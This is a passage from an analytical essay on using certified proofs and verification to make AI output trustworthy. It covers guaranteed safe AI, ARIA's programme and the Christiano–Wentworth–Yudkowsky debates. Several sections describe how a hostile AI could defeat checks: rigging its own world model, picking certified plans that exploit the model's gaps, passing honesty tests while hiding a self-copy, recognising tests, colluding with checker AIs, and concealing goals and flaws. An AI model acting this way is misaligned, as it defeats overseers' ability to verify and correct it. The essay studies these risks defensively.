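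Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, also thinks that solving a famous problem opens up new areas to study, but he cautions that many mathematicians lost interest in finite simple groups after Daniel Gorenstein announced their classification in 1983, although rich questions remained. He wants universities to hire people who return to such questions. Some researchers are already looking for ideas in OpenAI's papers. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched the papers on 38 of the problems for reusable lemmas and constructions. This search may be worthwhile, though OpenAI's choice of problems determined where Xie looked.

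In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often it failed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises statistics on the number of problems attempted, and Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 372 out of about 4,000, roughly 9%. That total helps people judge the model's ability, but without a list of the failures, they can't tell whether a problem missing from the release was too hard, was never attempted or has a solution that OpenAI withheld.

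The company also plans to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. These events answer the complaint that nobody understands the proofs, but they give mathematicians another reason to study OpenAI's questions instead of their own. A month earlier, Tao (2026) wrote that good problems are now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions.

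These are reactions from a few months of rapid change, so they don't measure how far mathematicians have changed what they work on.

### What scientists choose to study

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a study by Hao and colleagues of papers published between 1980 and 2025, mainly in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that engagement between scientists also fell by 22%, and links the narrower range of topics to a move towards areas with plenty of data.

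*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) looked at 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. Typical topics in both fields shifted faster after 2022, especially in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The study describes its measures as coarse, and much else happened in medicine after 2022.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and to attract more citations, although using AI only as a tool is associated with less novelty in what people study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions settings in which AI shifted attention towards less explored areas. All of these findings are correlations, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that affect their topics. Still, researchers could cause a shift towards data-rich topics just by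 picking questions that their tools answer well, without any hostile AI. An AI with the goal of keeping people away from a subject could hide its influence in such a trend.

### Precautions

The simplest precaution is for people to write the questions before the system sees them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that works this way. Mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board reviews them, and every problem must have a solution that a computer can check. Because the list is fixed, Epoch AI can report how many problems AI has failed to solve.

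Even if the questions are set in advance, someone can still choose which attempts people see. For some problems in First Proof, a set of research questions for AI systems, people chose the best of a few attempts, and OpenAI presented that one. Readers need to know about the failures too, as they would when judging a forecaster's record. When a committee has to vote on certified options, it can draw the order at random or use members' full rankings, so that nobody can control the result by setting the agenda.

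Another precaution is to get explanations from systems with opposing interests. In the example of the security scores, a rival system whose goal was to make the program look bad would have reason to prove a score of 1. This only works if the rival can find that proof and its interests really are opposed. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cited when proving theorems from Euclid's *Elements*. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, and this held across different models. Two AI systems may therefore emphasise the same points and overlook the same ones without colluding.

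People can also require each factual sentence of an explanation to cite a certified theorem that implies it. If the system writes that a design "resists every attack", the cited theorem might cover only attackers with limited computing time who can't measure how long the program takes. The system would then have to correct the sentence. Hickey's checked restatements do this for specifications. The method can't certify a remark such as "this is the main weakness", because no theorem establishes which weakness matters most, so the system should label such remarks as its opinion.

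For results that matter a great deal, a person who understands the argument can explain it and answer questions. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an advisory group's paper based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, treats this as part of an author's ordinary duties. The group also asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton suggest choosing one interesting theorem, submitting it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and sending someone who can defend its definitions and take questions from the floor.

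This is slow, and it currently earns mathematicians less credit than solving a new problem. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that "motivated explanations", which show why an argument works and how someone might have thought of it, receive the kind of academic credit traditionally given to new proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for universities to change what they reward. It recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that people decide where the subject goes next.

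## Certifying plans and machines that act in the physical world

We can prove that a program sorts lists because the program, the lists and the word "sorted" all have exact definitions. A drone, the wind and the people below do not, so certifying that the drone is safe requires first describing them all mathematically. The proof then applies to that description rather than to the physical drone and its surroundings.

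Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to do this for AI systems in general. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. They call the approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

- The *safety specification* defines which effects on the world are acceptable.
- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
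- The *verifier* provides a certificate that the system meets the specification if the model is right, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

As with proof-carrying code, none of this requires people to understand or trust the AI system.

### Keeping a drone inside a fence

Suppose a drone flies straight out from its base, and the specification is that it must never go more than 100 metres away. The world model is that the drone can always slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second, even in the strongest wind it will meet. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs at most *v*²/4 metres to stop.

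The certificate is a single quantity, the drone's distance from base plus *v*²/4. The proof runs as follows.

1. The quantity starts at 0, because the drone is at its base and not moving.
2. The controller brakes in time to keep the quantity from rising above 100. At 64 metres and 12 metres per second, for example, it is 64 + 36 = 100, so the drone must brake.
3. While the drone brakes at 2 metres per second every second, each metre it travels adds 1 to the distance and takes 1 off *v*²/4. If it brakes harder, the total falls.
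4. The quantity therefore never exceeds 100. Since *v*²/4 is never negative, the distance never exceeds 100 either.

Engineers call this kind of quantity a barrier function. For a machine with many moving parts, writing one by hand may be hopeless. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), considers neural networks a promising alternative. An AI system trains a network to serve as the barrier function, and a small trusted checker confirms that the network has the required properties.

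Dalrymple and colleagues regard requirements like the drone's as routine in robotics. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. As with software, the drone's short rule also leaves things out, so the drone could obey it and still injure someone when it lands.

### One in a million, if the model is right

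Real models usually include probabilities. Suppose that in the model, the chance of a gust too strong for the brakes is one in a million per flight, and the verifier proves that the drone stays inside the fence unless such a gust occurs. The certificate then shows that the chance of an escape is at most one in a million per flight, according to the model.

Suppose the engineers also think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Perhaps nobody considered ice on the propellers, which halves the braking. At 64 metres and 12 metres per second, the drone now needs 72 metres to stop instead of 36, so it ends up 136 metres from base. If the drone escapes whenever the model is wrong, the overall chance of an escape is

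0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.010001, or about 1%.

A better proof would hardly lower the total. If the verifier lowered its limit to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1%, whereas reducing the doubt about the model to 0.1% would cut it to about a tenth of that. But the 1% is the engineers' judgement, and no checker can confirm it.

The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan with a proof will work for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A drone that makes ten decisions a second takes 12,000 steps in a 20-minute flight. If *ε* is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of success is 98.8% for one flight but about 30% for a hundred flights without a failure.

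These calculations treat errors in the model as random, but a hostile producer can look for them. Suppose 1,000 flight plans all have valid certificates, and 10 of them pass over a factory chimney whose hot air the model leaves out. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of passing over the chimney, but a producer that knows about the chimney and wants the drone to escape can pick one of those 10 plans every time.

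### Who writes the model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The levels in between include black-box simulators, models that human experts have fully audited, and models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, which gives them the best understanding of their assumptions. For the world economy or an ecosystem, an AI system would probably have to produce much of the model.

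If that AI system is also the producer, it can make its own proof easier. For the drone, it could write into the world model that the propellers give full thrust at any temperature. The checker would not detect this error, because the proof takes the model as given. Tests against past flights would also miss it if all those flights took place in warm weather. The world model is therefore part of the trusted base, and people have to review it as carefully as the specification.

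The model can be easier to review if it doesn't have to predict too much. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof has to cover. For example, the model could allow a person in the field to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, which requires no theory of why people walk. Like an extra requirement in a software specification, an extra possibility is safe to accept from an untrusted AI, because it can only make the proof harder. The drawback is that a very cautious model may make it impossible to prove that any flight by the drone is safe.

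As another precaution, Ammann proposes software that checks, while the machine runs, whether new observations fit the model and reports anything odd. The drone could test its brakes near the base at the start of every flight and land if they were too weak. Ammann also describes machines with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where the certificate covers the three together. An untrusted AI could then fly the drone, provided that the monitor hands over to the backup while there is still room to stop. If ice formed at 64 metres, the monitor would not have enough warning to do this.

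### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build the checks into the equipment. Their *provable contracts* are rules that secure hardware enforces before a machine acts. This is supposed to make forbidden actions impossible, whereas a person can break a law and risk the penalty. In a drone, a sealed chip could control the power to the motors and switch it on only after checking a proof that the flight plan stays within the permitted area. Further rules would govern changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote under a precisely defined procedure.

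Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They would require a proof at every stage, including one that the designed molecule is safe for humans. They would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

In the discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), a reader defending such proposals lists some narrower safeguards, including AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if tampered with.

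These safeguards need very different world models. To certify that a chip stops working after 30 days, engineers have to model the chip and the ways somebody might interfere with its clock, whereas they would have to model humans to certify that a new molecule is safe for people.

### The objections

Dickson argues that nobody will be able to do the second kind of modelling soon, and that even simple machines come with weaker guarantees than people suppose. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce failures from about 50 in 100 missions to about 40.

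Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes of one exceptionally simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

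To simulate a body, someone would also have to measure its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at that level of detail would take up about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells, which people have to infer from observations.

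Society may be even harder to model. Dickson considers a proof that a chatbot's reply will not misinform anyone. The reply might end up in a private email or a political speech, so the person building the model wouldn't know whose mind to represent. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Finally, a buyer has to know that the proof describes the machine they received. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden extra circuit, and the buyer might have to take it apart to find out. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it at all. This problem is milder for software proofs, because people can compare two copies of a program bit by bit.

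### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, agreeing with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He argues that nobody needs a method that can verify every program, which critics often object is impossible, because engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. The same applies to machines, and the drone's proof was short because its fence and brakes were simple.

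He also disputes the claim that science lacks complete rules. He argues that physicists' current theories cover everything in ordinary human experience. These theories hold at energies up to about ten billion times that of a chemical bond. Engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits based on this physics, and some scientists are already writing their models in Lean.

One participant was willing to bet against the claim about physics, expecting at least one common everyday experience to depend on physics that nobody yet understands. They also argued that someone who knew today's fundamental theory but had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Scientists fill these gaps with measurements and approximations chosen for each case, and a formal proof would have to justify all of them. Another participant, who defended Omohundro's view of physics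 at length, still said the critic was probably right about formal verification.

Another reader, who strongly favours proof-carrying code, raised a different difficulty. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but can't write down the requirement that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because that would mean describing every weakness of every other system. The drone's fence avoids this problem by limiting where the drone goes instead of what happens to other people, but nobody knows of a comparable fence for a piece of DNA.

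The reader who listed the narrower safeguards thinks that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one people are making. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens requires no simulation of the human body. That seems right, and such a machine would be useful. But an AI system capable of designing a new virus would not choose a known one, so the proof would not cover the virus it designed.

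Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate enough models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the untrusted AI, in a form that nobody can read. An attacker also needs to predict only one route to success, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

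When pressed, Omohundro said he wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, for example by proving that hardware does not leak its cryptographic keys. This is a more limited aim than proving that a human-like mind will always behave safely. A participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He hopes that sensors with provable limits on what they reveal could make treaties against hidden AI acceptable to all sides, but says he doesn't yet understand how that would play out.

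Approximate models still save lives. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. Drug regulation, which advocates of proof like to cite, is similar. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds by testing drugs on people, because nobody can calculate them from a model of the body.

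### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's leadership and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts. Researchers would develop a language and software for world models, specifications and certificates. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then show that an AI "gatekeeper" could make AI safe to use in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for the third part.

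ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI companies would soon provide most of what the programme needed, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million went to the software tools instead.

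ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces that the agency will not hold the planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects can finish. The trials were meant to show that a gatekeeper was much safer than giving people general access to a chatbot. ARIA had thought high-risk AI might not become openly available, but says the pace of progress has proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

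One first-round team studied medicine supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how the chains work and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful preparation, but it is far from a certified system that delivers drugs.

By December 2026 the programme focused on cybersecurity. ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It was still building and testing its open-source tools. Dalrymple's favourite test case in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of their own wires. A proof about the firewall would help protect these physical systems without requiring a model of electricity or water.

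One precedent is an American military research programme whose verified software included seL4. Ammann reports that the programme's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs applied to the software and did not cover physical parts such as the rotor, which the pilots still had to trust.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will have to concentrate on reviewing specifications and assumptions. The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly. But Ammann lists how much they can help as an open question, since that still "depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

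## Handling work that has no certificate

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system how to respond to a new epidemic. The system can certify that its vaccine deliveries stay within the budget and that no clinic receives more doses than it can refrigerate. It can't certify that the vaccine works, that people will agree to take it or that closing schools is worth the lost teaching. The ministry can test the vaccine in a trial if it can wait a few months. But it can't run the epidemic twice to compare two school policies, and even a perfect forecast of both wouldn't show how to weigh deaths against lost teaching.

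Much of what people want from a superhuman system resembles the question about schools more than the one about deliveries. Hubinger and colleagues considered asking powerful models only for machine-checkable proofs, and judged that almost none of the outputs people want can be formally verified. One use Hubinger's group has in mind is predicting what a long research project would produce, and no program can decide whether the resulting report is good.

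AI systems may also be less reliable at work that has no certificate, even if they have no hostile goals. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that training can reward a model for being right where exact checkers exist, but that elsewhere only its audience's approval shapes what it learns. A model that advises a ministry on schools may therefore say what the ministry likes to hear.

### Whether certified work could be enough

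In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that using AI only for safe tasks protects nobody from other developers' AI. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He therefore thinks the leader would have to use its system for a "pivotal" act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, which he calls a mild overestimate of what this would take.

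He then argues that people could not check such a plan:

1. If people could carry out the act with what they already know, they wouldn't need the AI.
2. The AI's plan must therefore rely on facts about the world that people don't know.
3. People who don't know those facts can't work out everything the plan would do.

He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they have never heard of.

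This argument applies to plans that act on the physical world. The thirteenth-century reader could check a proof that the machine cools a room, but would have to take the physics in it on trust. The argument doesn't apply to pure mathematics, where a proof can use completely new ideas and still pass a simple checker.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022) that he shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm but thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided. In his view, AI could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile AI could otherwise exploit to grow. For instance, a hostile AI may be unable to take over a server that runs verified software. Christiano also points out that a company able to destroy everyone's chips could dictate terms to governments,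 which would see it as a threat to their existence.

If Christiano is right, certified outputs don't have to save the world on their own. But much of the safety research he hopes for has no certificate, so its value depends on how well people can check it by reading and testing it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano writes that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". John Wentworth challenges this kind of claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks the common intuition that checking is easier comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

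In the discussion that followed, Christiano answered that a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt and ask for another. A different reader said that the program's author should have to supply a proof. Both replies amount to demanding a certificate, so they don't help with work that can't have one.

Christiano also argues from everyday life that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expects almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That chance may deter a fraudster who fears prison,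 but it would deter an AI system less if a single undetected flaw would let the system achieve all its goals.

Christiano's argument is stronger for flaws that somebody points out. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm one that another person or AI has found, if necessary by attacking the program. Christiano looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them, and he asked for counterexamples.

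Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common. He thinks the unreliability of juries suggests that ordinary people often can't confirm a real flaw in a lawyer's case when the other lawyer points it out. Another reader found this unconvincing, since jurors may misunderstand or ignore the rules. Christiano suggested testing the matter by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm after someone has pointed them out.

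One participant asked what happens after people fix the flaw. They can ask the AI for another and fix that too, but if the AI eventually reports no more flaws, that doesn't show that the work is sound. The claim that a piece of work has no flaws usually has no short certificate, just like the claim that a rota is impossible.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that customers often don't know what to look for. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Even if an AI gave him a proof that a certain fridge was best for his long-term values, he couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. He expects safety research delegated to AI to have similar hidden defects, though he still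 thinks delegation has a significant chance of success.

A reader of that essay objected that a buyer with little time doesn't need the best fridge, only one that makes life better than having no fridge. That standard is fair for fridges, because their makers don't want to harm the buyer and a buyer who gets a bad one can choose a different one next time, but it is a poor standard for designing a powerful AI system, since a flawed system may prevent people from replacing it.

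### A safety method that passes every test

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a way to train a more powerful successor to answer honestly. The system supplies a training method and a proof that its code implements the method. The developer uses the method to train a small model, then asks the model 10,000 questions with known answers. The model gets all of them right, so its error rate on questions of this kind is probably below 0.03%.

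A model that reports what it believes would pass, but so would one that reports what a careful examiner would conclude from the available evidence. Their answers are the same whenever the examiner can find out the truth, which includes all 10,000 questions, since the developer had to know the answers to score them. If the developer initially thought the two kinds of model were equally likely, the test results give no reason to change that view. The difference would matter if the successor secretly copied itself to another computer and left clean records. The honest model would report the copy, and the other would report that the records show nothing unusual.

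If a rival AI points out this problem, the developer can test for it by letting the model see someone move a file while the examiner's log shows the file in its old place. If the model says that nobody moved the file, the method has failed, and the developer can see this without trusting the rival. This supports Christiano, because someone who would never have thought of the test can run it in an afternoon.

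But a more capable model might recognise the false log as a test and tell the truth only because it expects the developer to know the answer. To expose that model, the developer would have to ask a question they really can't answer, and then nobody could score the reply. A critic of a program can settle an argument by attacking the program, but here the decisive demonstration might be the successor's escape. A critic also can't demonstrate a flaw that appears only in models more powerful than anyone has safely trained, even if they can describe it. Wentworth's doubts seem justified here.

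A rival AI that checks the work might also stay silent about harm it finds. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants staples and designs a machine, while a second AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer could promise the checker half the universe for letting a harmful design through.

Checking safety research is easier than doing it when someone is willing to point out the flaws and can demonstrate them on a small scale. But the research that matters most may have flaws that nobody can demonstrate that way.

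### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

A system restricted to certified proofs can now be useful in mathematics, though early sceptics thought it would be nearly useless. Yudkowsky's comparison of overly safe AI to a sponge, which does nothing dangerous and doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world, no longer holds there. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. Developers of verified software have benefited too, as the new Lean kernels show.

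The count doesn't measure progress on safety, because djbinder ranks problems by how often papers mention them. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in a certain strip. Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented if true but rate its practical value as "none". The result removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the random versions are already fast. Aaronson welcomed the October results but knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, and he lists "figuring out alignment" among the things still to do.

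Certified mathematics could help with safety if researchers can state their questions as theorems. For example, they might ask whether a training method must produce a model that reports its beliefs, given certain assumptions about the training data. An AI system might settle in hours a question that would take people years. But even with the right theorem, people would have to decide whether real training satisfies its assumptions.

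Verified software helps more directly, since people can use it to contain AI systems and to protect other computers from them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of proofs about DNA, broadly favours using AI to build verified tools. Building such tools fits Christiano's idea of reducing the danger gradually, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because neither a verified operating system nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis stops another company from building a dangerous AI.

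### The price of refusing

The safest way to handle uncertified work is to refuse it. The ministry would then decide about schools without the AI's advice. This has a drawback even if nobody else uses AI, because the ministry's own judgement is also uncertified and may well be worse than the AI's.

Accepting only certified outputs is a bigger disadvantage when rivals are less strict. Suppose 30% of the work in a ten-month research project can be certified, and AI does that part instantly. The project still takes seven months. A rival whose AI does all the work ten times as fast, certified or not, finishes in one month. The strict developer could match that only if 90% of the work could be certified.

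Yudkowsky expects restraint to fail under such pressure. He thinks even an agreement among all the leading developers would only gain time unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Christiano agrees that coordination of this kind has often failed, but he thinks ordinary policy work is much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thinks humanity is to survive.

The pressure to accept uncertified work varies by task. A developer with plenty of proved theorems loses little by refusing unproved ones. A general has far more to lose by waiting for human staff to reach their own conclusions when the opponent takes an AI's advice within minutes. Advice about a war is also among the hardest things to certify.

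### Splitting the work into parts

People can reduce the uncertified part of a task without refusing the whole task. In the epidemic, the ministry could demand a certificate for the deliveries and a proof that the simulation software follows its equations. It could also run a trial of the vaccine and leave the decision about schools to elected politicians.

Sometimes a small change to the task makes checking possible. A reader of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of websites that don't let users submit HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of it is harmless. These sites accept a simpler format such as Markdown instead, which limits what users can do but makes safety much easier to ensure.

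Someone still has to make sure the parts work together. Wentworth describes 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that their company can't test as a whole. When the product fails, the person who made one of the connectors can't tell whether it was to blame. If each part independently has a 99% chance of fitting with the rest, the whole product works only 37% of the time. Certificates for individual parts don't cover a requirement that is missing from every specification. An AI system that decides how to divide the task can also put a harmful choice in a part that has no certificate.

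Christiano proposed a model in which a person passes parts of a question to AI assistants, who keep dividing them until each piece is small enough to answer directly. Wentworth says his main response is "to run away screaming", because every handover repeats the difficulties of delegation. Certificates for the smallest pieces would remove some of those difficulties, but not the risk that someone divided the question badly.

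### Accepting weaker checks

A check that is sometimes wrong may still be much better than none. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that uses AI judges to check ordinary written reasoning. It rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each of which must cite a known result, perform a calculation or use a fact stated in the problem. The judges then assess whether that justification accounts for everything that changed in the step.

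For example, suppose a problem asks for every number *x* with *x*² = 3*x*, and the solution divides both sides by *x* to get *x* = 3. Dividing by *x* is allowed only if *x* isn't 0, and nothing in the problem or the earlier steps rules out 0. A judge should therefore reject the step, which misses the solution *x* = 0.

Saldivar and Slivinski ran the system on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 answers and declined to certify 80. Of the certified answers, 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The AI that wrote the solutions was right on 83.8% of all 185 questions, so the check roughly halved the error rate but left 43% of the questions unanswered. A few of the nine mismatches may be errors in the key. A panel of four AI judges favored the system's answer on two of the nine and the key's on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

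A much simpler method did equally well. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two ordinary AI models how confident they were in each answer. Of each model's 105 highest-scoring answers, 97 and 98 were right. The step-by-step method did better on 95 proofs that each contained a deliberate error, catching 90 of them, while a single overall judgement caught 79. Nearly all of the difference came from hidden assumptions like the one about dividing by *x*. The methods also made different mistakes, so combining them helped. Of the 67 answers that all three accepted, 65 were right.

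These figures give far less assurance than a proof does. If a piece of advice depends on ten certified answers and each has an independent 91.4% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 41%. Nobody has tested the system against a producer trained to fool its judges. The judges may also miss a misreading of the question, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least", because every later step can still be correct.

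The method also works less well further from mathematics. On a separate set of science questions, it certified all 7 general physics questions but only 7 of the 22 in organic chemistry. Its three kinds of justification don't suit statistics or experiments. A question such as whether to close schools also has no answer key to measure the judges against.

### Building up from certified tools

People could also use certified outputs to check more ambitious ones, as Tor Økland Barstad proposes in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022). They ask an untrusted system for a narrow program that produces answers and is as easy as possible to verify, rather than for the answers themselves. They might request a physics simulator, for example, and test it against existing data. Each program they accept helps them verify more complicated ones, until they can build an AI system they have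 good reason to trust.

Barstad adds several precautions. People can ask one copy of the system for the answer and another for the program, without telling either about the other request, and compare the results. Several AI systems, and human programmers where possible, can write the same component. An AI that looks for bugs can highlight lines of code or supply inputs that cause errors, so it doesn't need to write persuasive explanations. Barstad claims that all this could bring the risk far below 50%, but not that it would remove the risk.

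By late 2026 people had taken some early steps of this kind, such as using the AI-written kernel con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Lean kernels, compilers and sandboxes have precise specifications, while "an AI system that people can trust" does not, so at some point people would have to move from certified tools to something they can only test and argue about. One reader similarly objected that finding the right specification is among the hardest parts of formal methods and that people can't easily hand it over to an unfriendly AI. The reader also noted that the system might see a flaw in the checks that people had missed, so each precaution only lowers the probability of disaster.

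The plan also takes time, and it needs the untrusted system to stay contained throughout. In Barstad's essay, an imaginary friend points out that another team will sooner or later build the same kind of AI and be less scrupulous.

### Relying on evidence about goals

Finally, people could accept uncertified work from systems whose goals they have some reason to trust. They would then have to judge those goals, which relying on certificates was supposed to make unnecessary. Good behaviour in tests can't settle whether the goals are trustworthy, and Yudkowsky adds that a system can deceive people even about how intelligent it is.

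Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal by experimenting on models that behave well only to deceive their developers, and that they can do this before such models are powerful enough to be dangerous. He also argues that a system is unlikely to hide its abilities for long, since training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. This argument gives a reason to expect hidden abilities to show, but it doesn't give one for hidden goals. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training.

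Even uncertain evidence about a system's goals is useful when combined with weak checks. If there is a 10% chance that the system has bad goals, and a 10% chance that a flaw it plants gets past the checks, the risk from one important piece of work is 1%. But a system clever enough to conceal its goals is probably also good at concealing flaws. If the checks miss half of the flaws it plants, the risk is 5%.

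A wrong judgement about a system's goals also does more damage than a faulty specification, because it affects all the uncertified work that people accept from the system, not just the outputs that depend on one specification.
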